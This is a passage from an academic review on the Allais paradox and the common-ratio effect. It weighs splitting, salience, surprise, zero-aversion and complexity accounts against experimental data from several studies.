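A weaker version, in which extra lines only nudge people, fits much better, but it is hard to distinguish from the claim that splitting a branch gives its prize more weight. The two would differ only over whether the nudge is part of how people ordinarily value gambles or a separate habit that split displays trigger, and Weber's experiment can't settle that.

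### A joint test of weighting and comparison

People may still sometimes compare options event by event. Bruhin and colleagues tested this directly in Lausanne with 283 participants, mostly students, using real payments. Every participant faced the same gambles in two blocks. In one block, a single die roll determined the outcome of both options, and in the other, each option had its own roll. The chances of each prize were identical in the two blocks, so any theory that values each gamble separately, as cumulative prospect theory does, predicts the same choices in both. Salience theory predicts the Allais effects only with separate rolls.

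The gambles came from the 2,400 problem and variations on it, with three sets of prizes and three sets of probabilities. In the classical version, raising the shared prize makes the safe option certain. In a general version, the shared prize rises to slightly less than the safe option's own prize, so neither option is certain. The experiment also included common-ratio problems.

| | Usual pattern | Opposite pattern |
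|---|---|---|
| Classical version, separate rolls | 26.7% | 6.0% |
| Classical version, one roll | 11.0% | 6.1% |
| General version, separate rolls | 25.4% | 6.1% |
| General version, one roll | 11.0% | 7.7% |

If we treat the opposite pattern as a measure of careless error, having one roll settle both options reduces the effect from about 21 points to 5 in the classical version and from 19 to 3 in the general one. Comparison seems to matter a great deal here, but salience theory can't explain the small effect that remains.

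Bruhin and colleagues tested whether these averages concealed different kinds of people by fitting a model with three types and assigning each participant to the most probable one. They classified 28% as following expected utility, 38% cumulative prospect theory and 34% salience theory, and few were hard to place. The salience type had a δ of 0.92, only a mild tilt towards salient events, and a strongly curved utility function. Together these are enough to produce the effect in the 2,400 problem with separate rolls. Salience theory also fitted the choices better than regret theory did.

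A further task gave some independent support to the classification. People often choose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one. Theories that value each gamble separately can't easily explain these preference reversals, but salience theory can. The rate of these reversals, minus the rate of reversals in the other direction, was 43% for the salience type, 33% for the expected utility type and 26% for the prospect theory type. The fitted model roughly matched the differences between types but underestimated the overall rate by 27 points.

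However, the single-roll block always showed the options in a table, which splits branches. In the low pair, the safe option's 2,400 filled two columns and its zero filled one, while the risky option's 2,500 filled one column and its zero filled two. Weber's split displays had the same imbalance.

Bruhin and colleagues tried to rule out an effect of splitting. Half of the participants saw the separate-roll gambles side by side in merged form, and the other half saw them in a table with up to six columns. The researchers argue that if splitting mattered, the two groups' results should have differed, and they hardly did. But in the four-column table of the low pair, each option shows its prize twice and its zero twice. Both options are therefore split nearly evenly, and Birnbaum and Schmidt had found that an even split changes little. Only the single-roll table splits the outcomes in a way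 that favours the safe option, and both groups saw that table. With the 1992 weights, stripped prospect theory predicts the effect in both separate-roll displays of the 2,400 problem and no effect in the single-roll table, just as salience theory does.

The sizes of the types are therefore uncertain. The prospect theory type in the fitted model uses the cumulative rule, which ignores splitting, so a person who responds to the number of branches would look like a salience type. The 34% may include some of these people. A cleaner experiment would keep the merged wording on the screen throughout and change only whether one roll or two decide the outcome.

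## Does grouping explain the common-ratio effect too?

In the usual common-ratio problem, people take 3,000 for sure over an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Every option pays either one prize or nothing, so no gamble has two unlikely outcomes with different prizes that people could mentally group. Merging does occur, though, because the usual wording of the 20% gamble combines two separate chances of nothing, much as Allais's low pair does. An experiment in Kiel tested whether this affects choices.

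### Surprise without grouping

Chan and Toyoizumi acknowledge that their model explains the two Allais patterns by different mechanisms. It needs grouping for Allais's original problem, but for common-ratio problems it relies on the convexity of the surprise function alone. To isolate that mechanism, take a series of gambles that all pay 1 on average, each offering a prize of 1/p with probability p. With f(x) = x^1.5, the score is

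S = (1 − p) × [√((1 − p)/p) − k]

| Chance of winning | 100% | 80% | 50% | 25% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Score, k = 1 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 3.19 | 8.86 |
| Score, k = 2.5 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.75 | −0.58 | −0.40 | 0.45 | 1.77 | 7.38 |

With k at 2.5, the score falls as the chance of winning drops from 100%, is lowest a little below 50%, and then rises, becoming positive below about 14%. Losing a nearly certain gamble is a large disappointment because the person expects to win, but losing a long shot hardly disappoints.

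This produces the effect in the usual example. With prizes in thousands, the sure 3,000 scores 0 and the 80% chance of 4,000 scores −2.29, so the person takes the sure amount. The 25% chance of 3,000 scores −0.37 and the 20% chance of 4,000 scores −0.29, so the person switches to the larger prize. With k at 2.5, the switch occurs whenever r is above about 1.34, a range that includes every value of r that works for Allais's own problem.

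The later version of the model, which multiplies expected value by a correction for surprise, also produces the common-ratio effect. Chan and Toyoizumi (2025), in *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices*, show that the value of a one-prize gamble in this version follows an S-shaped curve as the chance of winning rises. With their parameters, and with each gamble's prizes rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the 80% chance of 4,000 is worth only 1,863. The 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 737, against 639 for the 25% chance of 3,000. So the model still explains the common-ratio effect under the rescaling that removed its explanation of Allais's own problem.

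### Three axioms that rule out the effect

Schmidt and Seidl (2014), in *Reconsidering the common ratio effect*, looked for the cause by breaking the step between the two common-ratio choices into parts. Their version uses prizes of €3 and €4. Suppose someone prefers €3 for sure to an 80% chance of €4. Three axioms carry that preference over to the scaled-down choice:

- **Compound independence.** The person must also prefer a 25% chance of receiving the sure €3 to a 25% chance of playing the 80% gamble. This is the independence axiom, limited to gambles that take place in two stages.
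- **Reduction of compound lotteries.** The person values a two-stage gamble like a single draw with the probabilities multiplied out. A 25% chance of playing the 80% gamble becomes a 20% chance of €4, a 5% chance of nothing (from losing in the second stage) and a 75% chance of nothing (from never reaching it).
- **Coalescing.** The person values those two chances of nothing like one 80% chance of nothing.

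Together, the axioms imply that the person prefers a 25% chance of €3 to a 20% chance of €4. Anyone who shows the common-ratio effect, except by mistake, violates at least one axiom. Cumulative prospect theory satisfies coalescing, so under that theory the effect must come from violating compound independence.

### The Kiel common-ratio experiment

In June 2013, Schmidt and Seidl gave questionnaires to 162 undergraduates during classes at the University of Kiel. Each student answered one of four versions and received real money according to a marble drawn from an urn of 100. Because each student made only one choice, earlier questions could not influence the answers.

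| Version | Safe option | Risky option | Chose the risky option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up | €3 for sure | 1–80: €4; 81–100: nothing | 21 of 41 (51%) |
| Scaled-down, merged | 1–25: €3; 26–100: nothing | 1–20: €4; 21–100: nothing | 30 of 41 (73%) |
| Scaled-down, split | 1–25: €3; 26–100: nothing | 1–20: €4; 21–25: nothing; 26–100: nothing | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| Two-stage | 25% chance of reaching a second stage that pays €3 | 25% chance of reaching a second stage with an 80% chance of €4 | 20 of 40 (50%) |

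The difference between the merged and scaled-up versions is the ordinary common-ratio effect (p = 0.038). Splitting the losing branch almost removes the effect, and so does presenting the gamble in two stages. Schmidt and Seidl conclude that compound independence and reduction hold and only coalescing fails. They suggest that people give a bad outcome more weight when it is mentioned twice than when it is mentioned once.

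The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The direct test of coalescing, which compares the split and merged versions, has a p-value of 0.087, or 0.043 if one tests only for a difference in the expected direction. With about 40 students per version, the margin of error on any difference is roughly 20 percentage points, so the study could have missed a failure of compound independence or reduction as large as the 18-point failure of coalescing.

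Earlier two-stage experiments gave conflicting results. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 data, 80% took the sure amount in the scaled-up choice, 65% took the risky option in the scaled-down choice, and 78% took the safe option in the two-stage version. That matches the Kiel result. But Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found in 1998 that the share choosing the risky option rose from 38% in the scaled-up choice to 66% when people had to commit before the first stage. This suggests a different cause, and Schmidt and Seidl have no explanation for the discrepancy.

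### Is merging the common cause?

The usual wording of the common-ratio problem merges a 5% and a 75% chance of nothing, just as it does in Allais's low pair with a 1% and an 89% chance. Schmidt and Seidl combine their result with Birnbaum's 2004 experiment to argue that coalescing failures explain both effects.

TAX supports this reading. With its usual parameters, it values the 25% chance of €3 at €0.63, the merged 20% chance of €4 at €0.73 and the split version at €0.51. It therefore predicts a switch to the risky option only in the merged version. Stripped prospect theory predicts no difference between the merged and split versions. It correctly made the same prediction for Birnbaum's one-sided split of the risky option in Allais's low pair. If merging is the common cause, it is unclear why splitting the same branch should matter in Kiel but not in Birnbaum's experiment.

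The Kiel result is also compatible with mental grouping. Only the split display gives the risky option two unlikely outcomes with different prizes, a 20% chance of €4 and a 5% chance of nothing. A person who groups these two outcomes apart from the rest treats the gamble as the two-stage version, which lowers its score in the surprise model from −0.29 to −0.98. The safe option still scores −0.37, so the person now prefers it. The model thus explains the ordinary common-ratio effect by convexity and its disappearance in the split display by grouping. Schmidt and Seidl's data cannot distinguish this account from TAX.

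### What the other option would have paid

A third account relies on neither kind of grouping. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* lets the value of a result depend on what the other option would have paid. In its worked example, the utility of a choice is the prize received plus

1 − exp(−λ × (prize received − prize forgone))

Missing a prize therefore hurts much more than beating the alternative pleases. With λ at 0.003, missing 4,000 hurts about 20 times as much as missing 3,000. In the scaled-up choice, someone takes the sure 3,000 because gambling could leave them with nothing when they could have had 3,000, while taking the sure amount means missing at most an extra 1,000. In the scaled-down choice, if each option has its own draw, there is a 15% chance that the safer option pays nothing when the riskier one would have paid 4,000, and a 20% chance that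 the riskier option pays nothing when the safer one would have paid 3,000. Missing 4,000 is less likely but hurts so much more that they now choose the riskier option.

This form of utility includes regret theory as a special case. Its 2026 axioms keep independence but apply it to combinations of the prize received and the prize forgone. The violation appears only when choices are described by the prizes received alone. Choices described that way can also violate transitivity.

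Like regret theory's account of the common-consequence effect, this explanation requires a separate draw for each option. With the Kiel urn, one marble determined what either option would pay, so counterfactual utility predicts no common-ratio effect and no change when the losing branch is split. The explanation could still work if students imagined separate draws, but only if they did so in the merged version and not in the split one.

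### Preference or noise?

Scaling down the probabilities also makes mistakes more likely. Dividing both winning probabilities by four divides the difference in expected utility by four, so a random error of the same size sways more choices. Suppose a person obeys expected utility but makes normally distributed errors, and takes the safe option 84% of the time in the scaled-up choice. They will take it only about 60% of the time in the scaled-down choice, though their preferences haven't changed. (This can't explain the differences among the three scaled-down versions in Kiel, which offered the same prizes at the same overall probabilities.)

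McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid this problem by asking participants to state the prize that would make the two options equally good, once for the scaled-up pair and once for the scaled-down pair. Under expected utility, the two answers should be the same, and errors that average out to zero do not bias the comparison. The researchers found no evidence of a systematic common-ratio preference among 900 online participants.

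The main dispute is whether the errors average out. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, show that if errors affect utility symmetrically and utility is curved, the resulting errors in money are lopsided. Average valuations can then differ even for people who obey expected utility. Schneider and Shor (2016), in *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks*, found that responses to common-ratio problems differ systematically between choosing, pricing and rating.

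Echenique and Tserenjigmid propose a stricter test of choices, which counts an effect only if the majority prefers the safe option in one pair and the risky option in the other. By this test, 41% of 143 earlier experiments show the common-ratio effect and 7% show the reverse. In the 2024 valuation study's choice data, both figures are 10%. They attribute the difference to that study's wider range of prizes and probabilities, since earlier researchers mostly used combinations that tend to produce the effect.

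When people's preferences differ, noise can even reverse the majority choice. Suppose 60% of a group mildly prefer the safe option and choose it nine times out of ten, while the other 40% prefer the risky option so strongly that they almost never choose the safe one. In the scaled-up pair, 54% of choices are safe, but in the scaled-down pair, with the same noise, only about 38% are.

Repeated choices by the same person avoid this problem. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich make each choice 11 times and recorded how long they took. People usually take longer over close calls. The test therefore counts someone as preferring the safe option only if, within any given response time, they made at least as many safe choices as risky ones. If so, then in a wide class of models the person must really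 prefer the safe option, whatever the pattern of errors. The test revealed a preference in 89% of cases.

Among students with revealed preferences in both choices, 61%, 65% and 52% preferred the risky option in the three scaled-down pairs, compared with 9%, 12% and 14% in the matching scaled-up pairs. The common-consequence effect was much weaker. The share preferring the risky option rose from 37% to 52% in one problem and from 34% to 53% in another, and fell from 33% to 31% in a third. These results are good evidence that the common-ratio effect reflects real preferences, at least near the probabilities that Kahneman and Tversky used.

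### Do the same people show both effects?

If both effects had the same cause, people who showed one should tend to show the other. *Is it All Connected?* found this pattern, but measured each effect only once, at its classic probabilities. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) covered a much wider range, with 20 combinations of probabilities and 2,102 online participants.

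They linked the two effects by building both from three choices, for example:

- $27 for sure, or a 90% chance of $35
- $27 for sure, or a 9% chance of $35 with a 90% chance of $27
- a 10% chance of $27, or a 9% chance of $35

The choice between two long shots forms a common-ratio problem when paired with the choice that includes a 90% chance of $35, and a common-consequence problem when paired with the choice that includes the three-outcome gamble. For each choice, participants stated how large the larger prize would have to be to make the options equally good.

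The common-ratio preference grew as the scaling factor (0.1 in the example) fell, and it disappeared when the factor was 0.5 or 0.8. The common-consequence preference depended instead on the risky option's chance of winning in the scaled-up choice. It was small and positive when that chance was 80% or 90%, and clearly reversed when it was 30% or 50%.

Only 21.0% of observations showed both standard effects, rising to 28.9% near the classic probabilities. The most common single pattern, at 14.6%, combined the common-ratio effect with the reverse of the common-consequence effect. Much of the variety was noise. Judging by repeated answers, stable differences between people accounted for about 31% of the variation in each effect. But when McGranaghan and colleagues simulated the preferences without the noise, the mixed pattern was still the most common.

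These averages are a demanding test for theories based on merging. With a safe prize of $15, a 50% chance of winning in the scaled-up choice and a scaling factor of 0.2, participants' average answers can be set beside what the formulas imply, using the 1992 weights for stripped prospect theory and the usual parameters for TAX:

| Choice | Average answer for X | Stripped prospect theory | TAX |
|---|---|---|---|
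| $15 for sure, or a 50% chance of X | $38 | $40 | $45 |
| $15 for sure, or 10%: X; 80%: $15; 10%: nothing | $29 | $35 | $85 |
| 20% chance of $15, or 10% chance of X | $33 | $22 | $23 |

A larger amount means more caution. Both theories correctly predict more caution about the 50% gamble than about the long shot, which is the common-ratio effect. They also predict more caution about the three-outcome gamble than about the long shot, but the average participant was less cautious about the three-outcome gamble.

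Mental grouping does no better. Setting X = $31 makes the options' expected values almost equal, as the surprise model requires. In the choice with the three-outcome gamble, the two 10% outcomes form a group and the gamble scores −9.2, so the model predicts that people will choose the sure $15. In the long-shot choice, the 10% chance of $31 scores 2.5 and the 20% chance of $15 scores −2.1, so the model predicts that people will choose the riskier option. The average answers imply the opposite preference in both choices.

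McGranaghan and colleagues propose instead that people value a gamble partly by its "upside potential", which is the chance of winning something multiplied by the average value of the winnings. The three-outcome gamble keeps a 90% chance of winning something and adds a chance of a larger prize, so its upside potential is high. The researchers built the formula to fit these results and describe it as tentative.

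## Which features of the effect does grouping leave unexplained?

Splitting a gamble's branches changes people's choices while the prizes and probabilities stay the same. Researchers can also keep the display fixed and change the gambles. If grouping were the whole explanation, changes in the prizes or probabilities should matter only where they alter what people can group.

### What 83 experiments have in common

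Blavatskyy and colleagues reanalysed choices from earlier experiments on the common-consequence effect. They found usable data from 30 studies, with 83 experiments and 9,152 participants, by searching a database, following up references and writing to authors. They kept only the classic version, in which the high pair's safe option is certain and the lowest prize is nothing.

The usual pattern (safe, then risky) was significantly more common than its opposite in 38 of the 83 experiments, by a one-sided test at the 5% level. The opposite pattern was significantly more common in 17, and neither was in the other 28. The usual pattern was about three times as common as its opposite when prizes were hypothetical, but slightly less common when payments were real.

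Blavatskyy and colleagues then estimated how much each design feature changes the probability of each pattern when the other features stay the same. The table converts their estimates into percentage points for some typical changes:

| Change in design | Usual pattern | Opposite pattern | Does grouping predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical instead of real prizes | +10 | 0 | No |
| Hypothetical prizes ten times larger | +4 | 0 | No |
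| Real prizes ten times larger | +11 | −1 | No |
| Middle prize 96% of the top prize instead of 20% | +16 | +4 | Yes, but so does probability weighting |
| Simple gambles instead of compound or frequency formats | +14 | −2 | Yes |
| Best and worst prizes equally likely, instead of 10 to 1 | −1 | +10 | No |

The article describes its prize estimates as the effect of a 1% increase, but the regression uses logarithms, so they are the effect of multiplying the prize by about 2.7. The estimate for hypothetical prizes is uncertain, with a p-value of 0.11 after allowing for similarities between experiments in the same article. Nearly all the very large prizes were hypothetical, so it is hard to separate the effect of a prize's size from the effect of its being hypothetical.

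Grouping best explains the results for compound gambles. In an experiment by the economist John Conlisk, 44% of people who saw Allais's problem in its basic form showed the usual pattern and 7% showed its opposite. When Conlisk presented the options as compound gambles, 11% showed the usual pattern and 17% showed its opposite. A compound form can make the event with an 11% chance a separate stage in both pairs. The surprise model then predicts that the effect disappears, as in canonical split form. TAX also predicts a smaller effect, provided people don't merge the two chances of nothing.

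The accounts also predict a larger effect when the middle prize is close to the top one, but for a reason unrelated to grouping. The effect requires people to refuse the risky option in the high pair, and they rarely do so if its top prize is five times the sure amount and the stakes are small.

Grouping alone does not explain any effect of prize size. If every prize is ten times larger, a power function changes all the values by the same factor, so stripped prospect theory, TAX and the surprise model predict the same choices as before. They can explain an effect of size only by adding a utility function that flattens at high stakes.

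### When the best and worst prizes are equally likely

In Allais's high pair, the risky option takes 11 percentage points from the middle prize and gives ten to the best prize and one to winning nothing. Other experimenters divided the probability more evenly. In 16 of the 17 experiments with a significant reversal of the usual pattern, the chances of the best and worst prizes were within a factor of 1.5 of each other; the exception was Conlisk's compound version. In a 2013 experiment by Blavatskyy, where the best and worst prizes each had a 25% chance, 44% of people showed the opposite pattern and 4% the usual one.

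The common-consequence preference doesn't always reverse when the best and worst prizes are equally likely. In one of Birnbaum's 2007 experiments, where each had a 10% chance, 33% of participants showed the usual pattern and 15% its opposite. But the tendency to reverse is strong, and the preference did reverse in the valuations that McGranaghan and colleagues collected.

None of the grouping accounts explains a reversed Allais effect. With 25% chances of the best and worst prizes, stripped prospect theory implies the usual effect for people who value the top prize at 1.45 to 1.99 times the middle one. For TAX, the range is 1.58 to 4.31. Neither theory, with its usual parameters, implies the reversed effect for anyone. Nor does cumulative prospect theory, which implies the usual effect for a range of 1.45 to 2.48.

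The Kiel test with equal 10% chances suggests that merging isn't involved. About a fifth of the students showed the opposite pattern when the branches were merged, and about a quarter did when they were split.

### Why studies disagree about prize size

The cleanest comparison of prize sizes in the 83 experiments comes from the economists Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller, who put Allais's problem to a representative Dutch sample and to students in a laboratory. The top prize was always five times the middle one:

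| Top prize, in 2010 dollars | Usual pattern, Dutch sample | Usual pattern, students |
|---|---|---|
| $5.7 million, hypothetical | 34% | 29% |
| $28, hypothetical | 15% | 5% |
| $28, real | 19% | 7% |

Here the size of the prizes made a large difference, and real payment hardly any.

Another experiment, with 406 undergraduates at Rutgers University, seems to contradict this. It used the matching procedure from Weber's splitting experiment to find the top prize X at which each student liked both options equally. One group of 203 students saw middle prizes of $25,000 and $25, and the other saw $25,000 and $5. The students took part as a class requirement, so the small prizes were presumably hypothetical as well.

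In the first group, the average X was higher in the high pair than in the low pair. The gap was 70% of the middle prize when that prize was $25,000 and 59% when it was $25. In the second group, the gap was 93% at $25,000 and 69% at $5. The difference between large and small prizes was not statistically significant for either group in the main analysis, though a rank-based test found a smaller effect at $5.

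Huck and Müller fixed the top prize at five times the middle one, and at small stakes most people find that attractive enough to gamble in both pairs. When people gamble in both pairs, their choices don't reveal any further change in their attitude to risk, which matching can detect. The estimates of Blavatskyy and colleagues fit this reading, because larger prizes mainly reduced the share of people who took the risky option twice.

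When the Rutgers students made ordinary choices, with X set for each person from their earlier answers, the effect was smaller at small stakes but still clear. At the large stakes, the share of the first group choosing the risky option rose from 62% in the high pair to 87% in the low pair. At the small stakes, it rose from 53% to 77% or from 55% to 75%, depending on how the experimenter had set X.

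Matching has its own weakness, the lopsided errors that Echenique and Tserenjigmid described for the common-ratio effect. On balance, though, prize size seems mainly to affect how many people could switch.

### Taking away the sure thing

The Rutgers students also faced versions with no sure prize. For the first group, the experimenter halved every probability of winning. The high pair then offered either a 50% chance of $25,000 or a gamble with a 5% chance of X and a 44.5% chance of $25,000. The low pair offered either a 5.5% chance of $25,000 or a 5% chance of X. For the second group, the experimenter divided the probabilities by ten.

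| Probabilities of winning | Average X, high pair | Average X, low pair | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, original | $51,558 | $34,081 | $17,477 |
| First group, halved | $40,362 | $34,472 | $5,890 |
| Second group, original | $57,826 | $34,554 | $23,272 |
| Second group, divided by ten | $46,677 | $34,339 | $12,338 |

The effect shrank by about two thirds in the first group and by about half in the second, but it remained statistically significant in both. A special liking for certainty can therefore explain only part of the effect.

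Grouping does not explain the rest. With the halved probabilities, the risky option in the high pair divides its chance of winning between two branches. Under the 1992 curve, these branches get weights of 0.13 and 0.39, which total 0.52, while the safe option's single 50% branch gets 0.42. Stripped prospect theory therefore predicts that people will take the risky option for any X above $25,000, as does TAX. Both imply a gap of about $1,400 to $1,700 in the wrong direction, and cumulative prospect theory implies one of about $1,000 in the same direction. The surprise model doesn't produce the usual effect here either.

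The result may be partly an artefact of errors. In the versions without a sure prize, about half of the answers in the high pair and 60% in the low pair were at the lowest possible X, where errors can only push answers up. If the gamble with three outcomes led to more errors, the average X in the high pair would rise even without a real preference. Ordinary choices also gave a weaker result. With halved probabilities, 71% took the risky option in the high pair and 81% in the low pair, a significant difference. With probabilities divided by ten, the figures were 70% and 73%, and the difference was not significant.

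### Losses

In the 2007 article's other experiment, Weber used the same matching method to study losses. The 229 students faced three versions of the problem. The gains version had a middle prize of $250. The mirrored version turned every gain into a loss of the same size. The shifted version subtracted $249 from every prize, so the middle prize was $1 and the lowest was a loss of $249.

| | Gains | Mirrored losses | Shifted prizes |
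|---|---|---|---|
| People who showed the usual effect | 36% | 30% | 47% |
| People who showed the opposite | 15% | 11% | 13% |
| People consistent with expected utility | 48% | 59% | 39% |

For mirrored losses, the usual effect is also mirrored. People were more willing to gamble when the alternative was a sure loss of $250 than when both options would probably cost them nothing. The difference between the 36% and the 30% was not significant.

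Earlier studies had produced conflicting results. Camerer found a reversed effect in 1989 after subtracting a constant from small prizes, while Birnbaum found the usual effect after doing the same in 2007. Three other tests found no effect for losses or for gains of similar size. All of these studies relied on single choices, which may have missed some changes in attitude. Weber's matching method is more sensitive, but a programming error capped X at $50 in the shifted version, so the size of the effect in that version is unknown.

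These results do little to separate the theories. Merging two branches changes their total weight whether they lead to a gain or a loss, so stripped prospect theory predicts a mirrored effect, as do TAX and cumulative prospect theory. The shifted version is more suggestive. Its sure $1 is the only option in either pair that cannot lose money, and a larger share of people showed the effect than in the other two versions. Perhaps the sure option attracts people because it excludes a bad outcome rather than because it is certain.

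### Aversion to receiving nothing

In Allais's problem, the sure $1 million is also the only one of the four options that cannot pay zero. *Is the Allais Paradox Due to Appeal of Certainty* (Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher, 2020) calls an aversion to receiving nothing the zero effect, and points out that Allais's two pairs of options cannot distinguish it from a preference for certainty. The paper's experiment separates the two by using more values of the shared prize.

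The safe option was an 11% chance of $8 and an 89% chance of a shared prize. The risky option was a 10% chance of $10, a 1% chance of nothing and an 89% chance of the same shared prize, which took six values from $0 to $20. Someone who likes certainty should choose the safe option only when the shared prize is $8, because it then pays $8 for sure. Someone who dislikes zero should choose the safe option whenever the shared prize is more than $0, because it then always pays something.

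Of the 96 participants, 52% chose the same option all six times, as expected utility requires. Another 14% showed the zero pattern, compared with under 2% expected by chance. Nobody showed the certainty pattern. When the analysis allowed for mistaken choices, an estimated 26% truly had the zero pattern and none had the certainty pattern. The result was weaker with Allais's prizes. Among 153 online participants who made three choices, 20% showed the zero pattern, compared with 12.5% expected by chance, and 7% showed the certainty pattern.

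The experimenters then replaced one of the zeros with $1, either the lowest shared prize or the zero in the risky option's 1% chance of nothing. In the first version, the risky option can pay nothing in every choice, and the safe option never can. In the second, either both options in a choice can pay nothing or neither can. Someone who dislikes zero therefore has no reason to switch between choices in either version. The zero pattern fell from 14% to 3%.

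The table compares these findings with each theory's predictions (R is risky and S is safe). The predictions use the same parameters as before and assume that people merge branches with equal prizes:

| Shared prize | $0 | $5 | $8 | $10 | $16 | $20 | Switch between $0 and $8 survives the $1 changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking for certainty | R | R | S | R | R | R | Yes |
| Aversion to zero | R | S | S | S | S | S | No |
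| Cumulative prospect theory | R | S | S | S | S | S | Yes |
| Stripped prospect theory | R | R | S | R | R | R | Yes |
| TAX | R | S | S | S | S | S | No |
| Surprise model | R | S | S | S | R | R | No |

So grouping can mimic both effects. Stripped prospect theory mimics a liking for certainty, the pattern that nobody showed. TAX fully mimics the zero effect, including its disappearance. When the shared prize is $0, the risky option's 1% and 89% chances of nothing merge into a single 90% chance. Replacing either $0 with $1, as the test does, makes the prizes different, so they can no longer merge, and TAX then predicts a preference for the safe option.

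Two of the three main sessions showed the gambles in a table with separate columns for 89%, 10% and 1%. The zero pattern was as common there as with written-out gambles, which weakens this explanation because participants would have had to merge the columns in their heads. However, only 13 people showed the pattern in all three sessions.

A better test raises the lowest prize from nothing to $1 throughout, which removes the zeros without changing how outcomes merge. Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues ran this test with 198 participants in Australia and got mixed results. With zeros, 13% showed the common-ratio effect and 7% showed its opposite, while with $1 both figures were 11%, as an aversion to zero predicts. The common-consequence effect persisted: 21% showed it and 17% showed its opposite with zeros, compared with 24% and 16% with $1. These differences could easily be noise, because about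 19% of participants violated dominance by choosing a gamble and then rejecting an improved version of it.

The marble gambles provide stronger evidence. Their lowest prize was $2, so no option could pay nothing, yet the usual effect was large when the gambles were presented in merged form, and splitting removed it. An aversion to zero may add to the paradox in Allais's own problem, but it cannot explain either result.

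### Complexity

People may also dislike a gamble just for being complicated. In *Simplicity and Risk*, Puri (2025) found that people demand more compensation for risk as gambles become more complex, even when the gambles are otherwise similar. Participants also violated dominance more often when the gambles were more complex, and their dislike of complexity varied with cognitive ability. Puri's 2022 plan for the experiments describes gambles with 2, 4, 8 or 16 outcomes and similar averages and spreads.

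Researchers also dispute whether the weighting curve reflects an attitude to risk or the difficulty of the calculation. The economist Oprea asked people to value gambles such as a 10% chance of $25, and riskless "mirrors" such as 10% of $25 for certain. People misvalued both in much the same way, which suggests that the curve reflects the difficulty of the calculation. *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, by Banki and colleagues, attributes this match to the 75% of participants who made mistakes on the comprehension questions. Oprea replied in 2025 that the finding still holds on average among the other 25%. The dispute is about how people value single gambles, so it bears on Allais's problem only through the weighting curve.

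Dong and Mononen (2026), in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*, give axioms for models in which complexity has a cost of its own. In the simplest case, the cost κ depends only on n, the number of different prizes:

V = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ) − κ(n)

The cost κ(n) of an option with n prizes produces the common-consequence effect. In the high pair, the safe option has one prize and the risky option has three. In the low pair, both have two, so their costs are equal. A person shows the effect if the risky option's advantage in expected utility is positive but smaller than κ(3) − κ(1). The cost also produces the common-ratio effect, since only the scaled-up choice includes an option with a single prize.

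The formula also explains the Rutgers result that the grouping accounts miss. Without a sure prize, one option in the high pair still has two prizes and the other has three, so some of the effect should remain. Offsetting a fixed cost should also require a larger increase in X when the chance of winning X is smaller. The gap was indeed larger in the group whose probabilities were divided by ten than in the group whose probabilities were halved.

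Other results count against grouping. In the zero experiment, both options have two prizes whether the shared prize is $0 or $10, so under grouping a person should choose the same way both times, but the 13 people with the zero pattern did not. The formula also cannot produce a reversal when the best and worst prizes are equally likely. In the experiment by McGranaghan and colleagues, the average participant was less cautious about a three-outcome gamble than about a two-outcome long shot.

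Splitting is also a problem for a complexity penalty, because dividing a branch on the page does not change the number of different prizes. If the penalty depended on the number of lines instead, it would cancel in canonical split form and the effect would disappear, as it does. But splitting only the safe option in the low pair should then make that option less attractive and preserve the effect, whereas Birnbaum found that this split removed it. In the merged marble gambles, where the effect was much larger than in most versions of Allais's problem, all four options have two prizes and two lines, so a complexity penalty predicts no effect.
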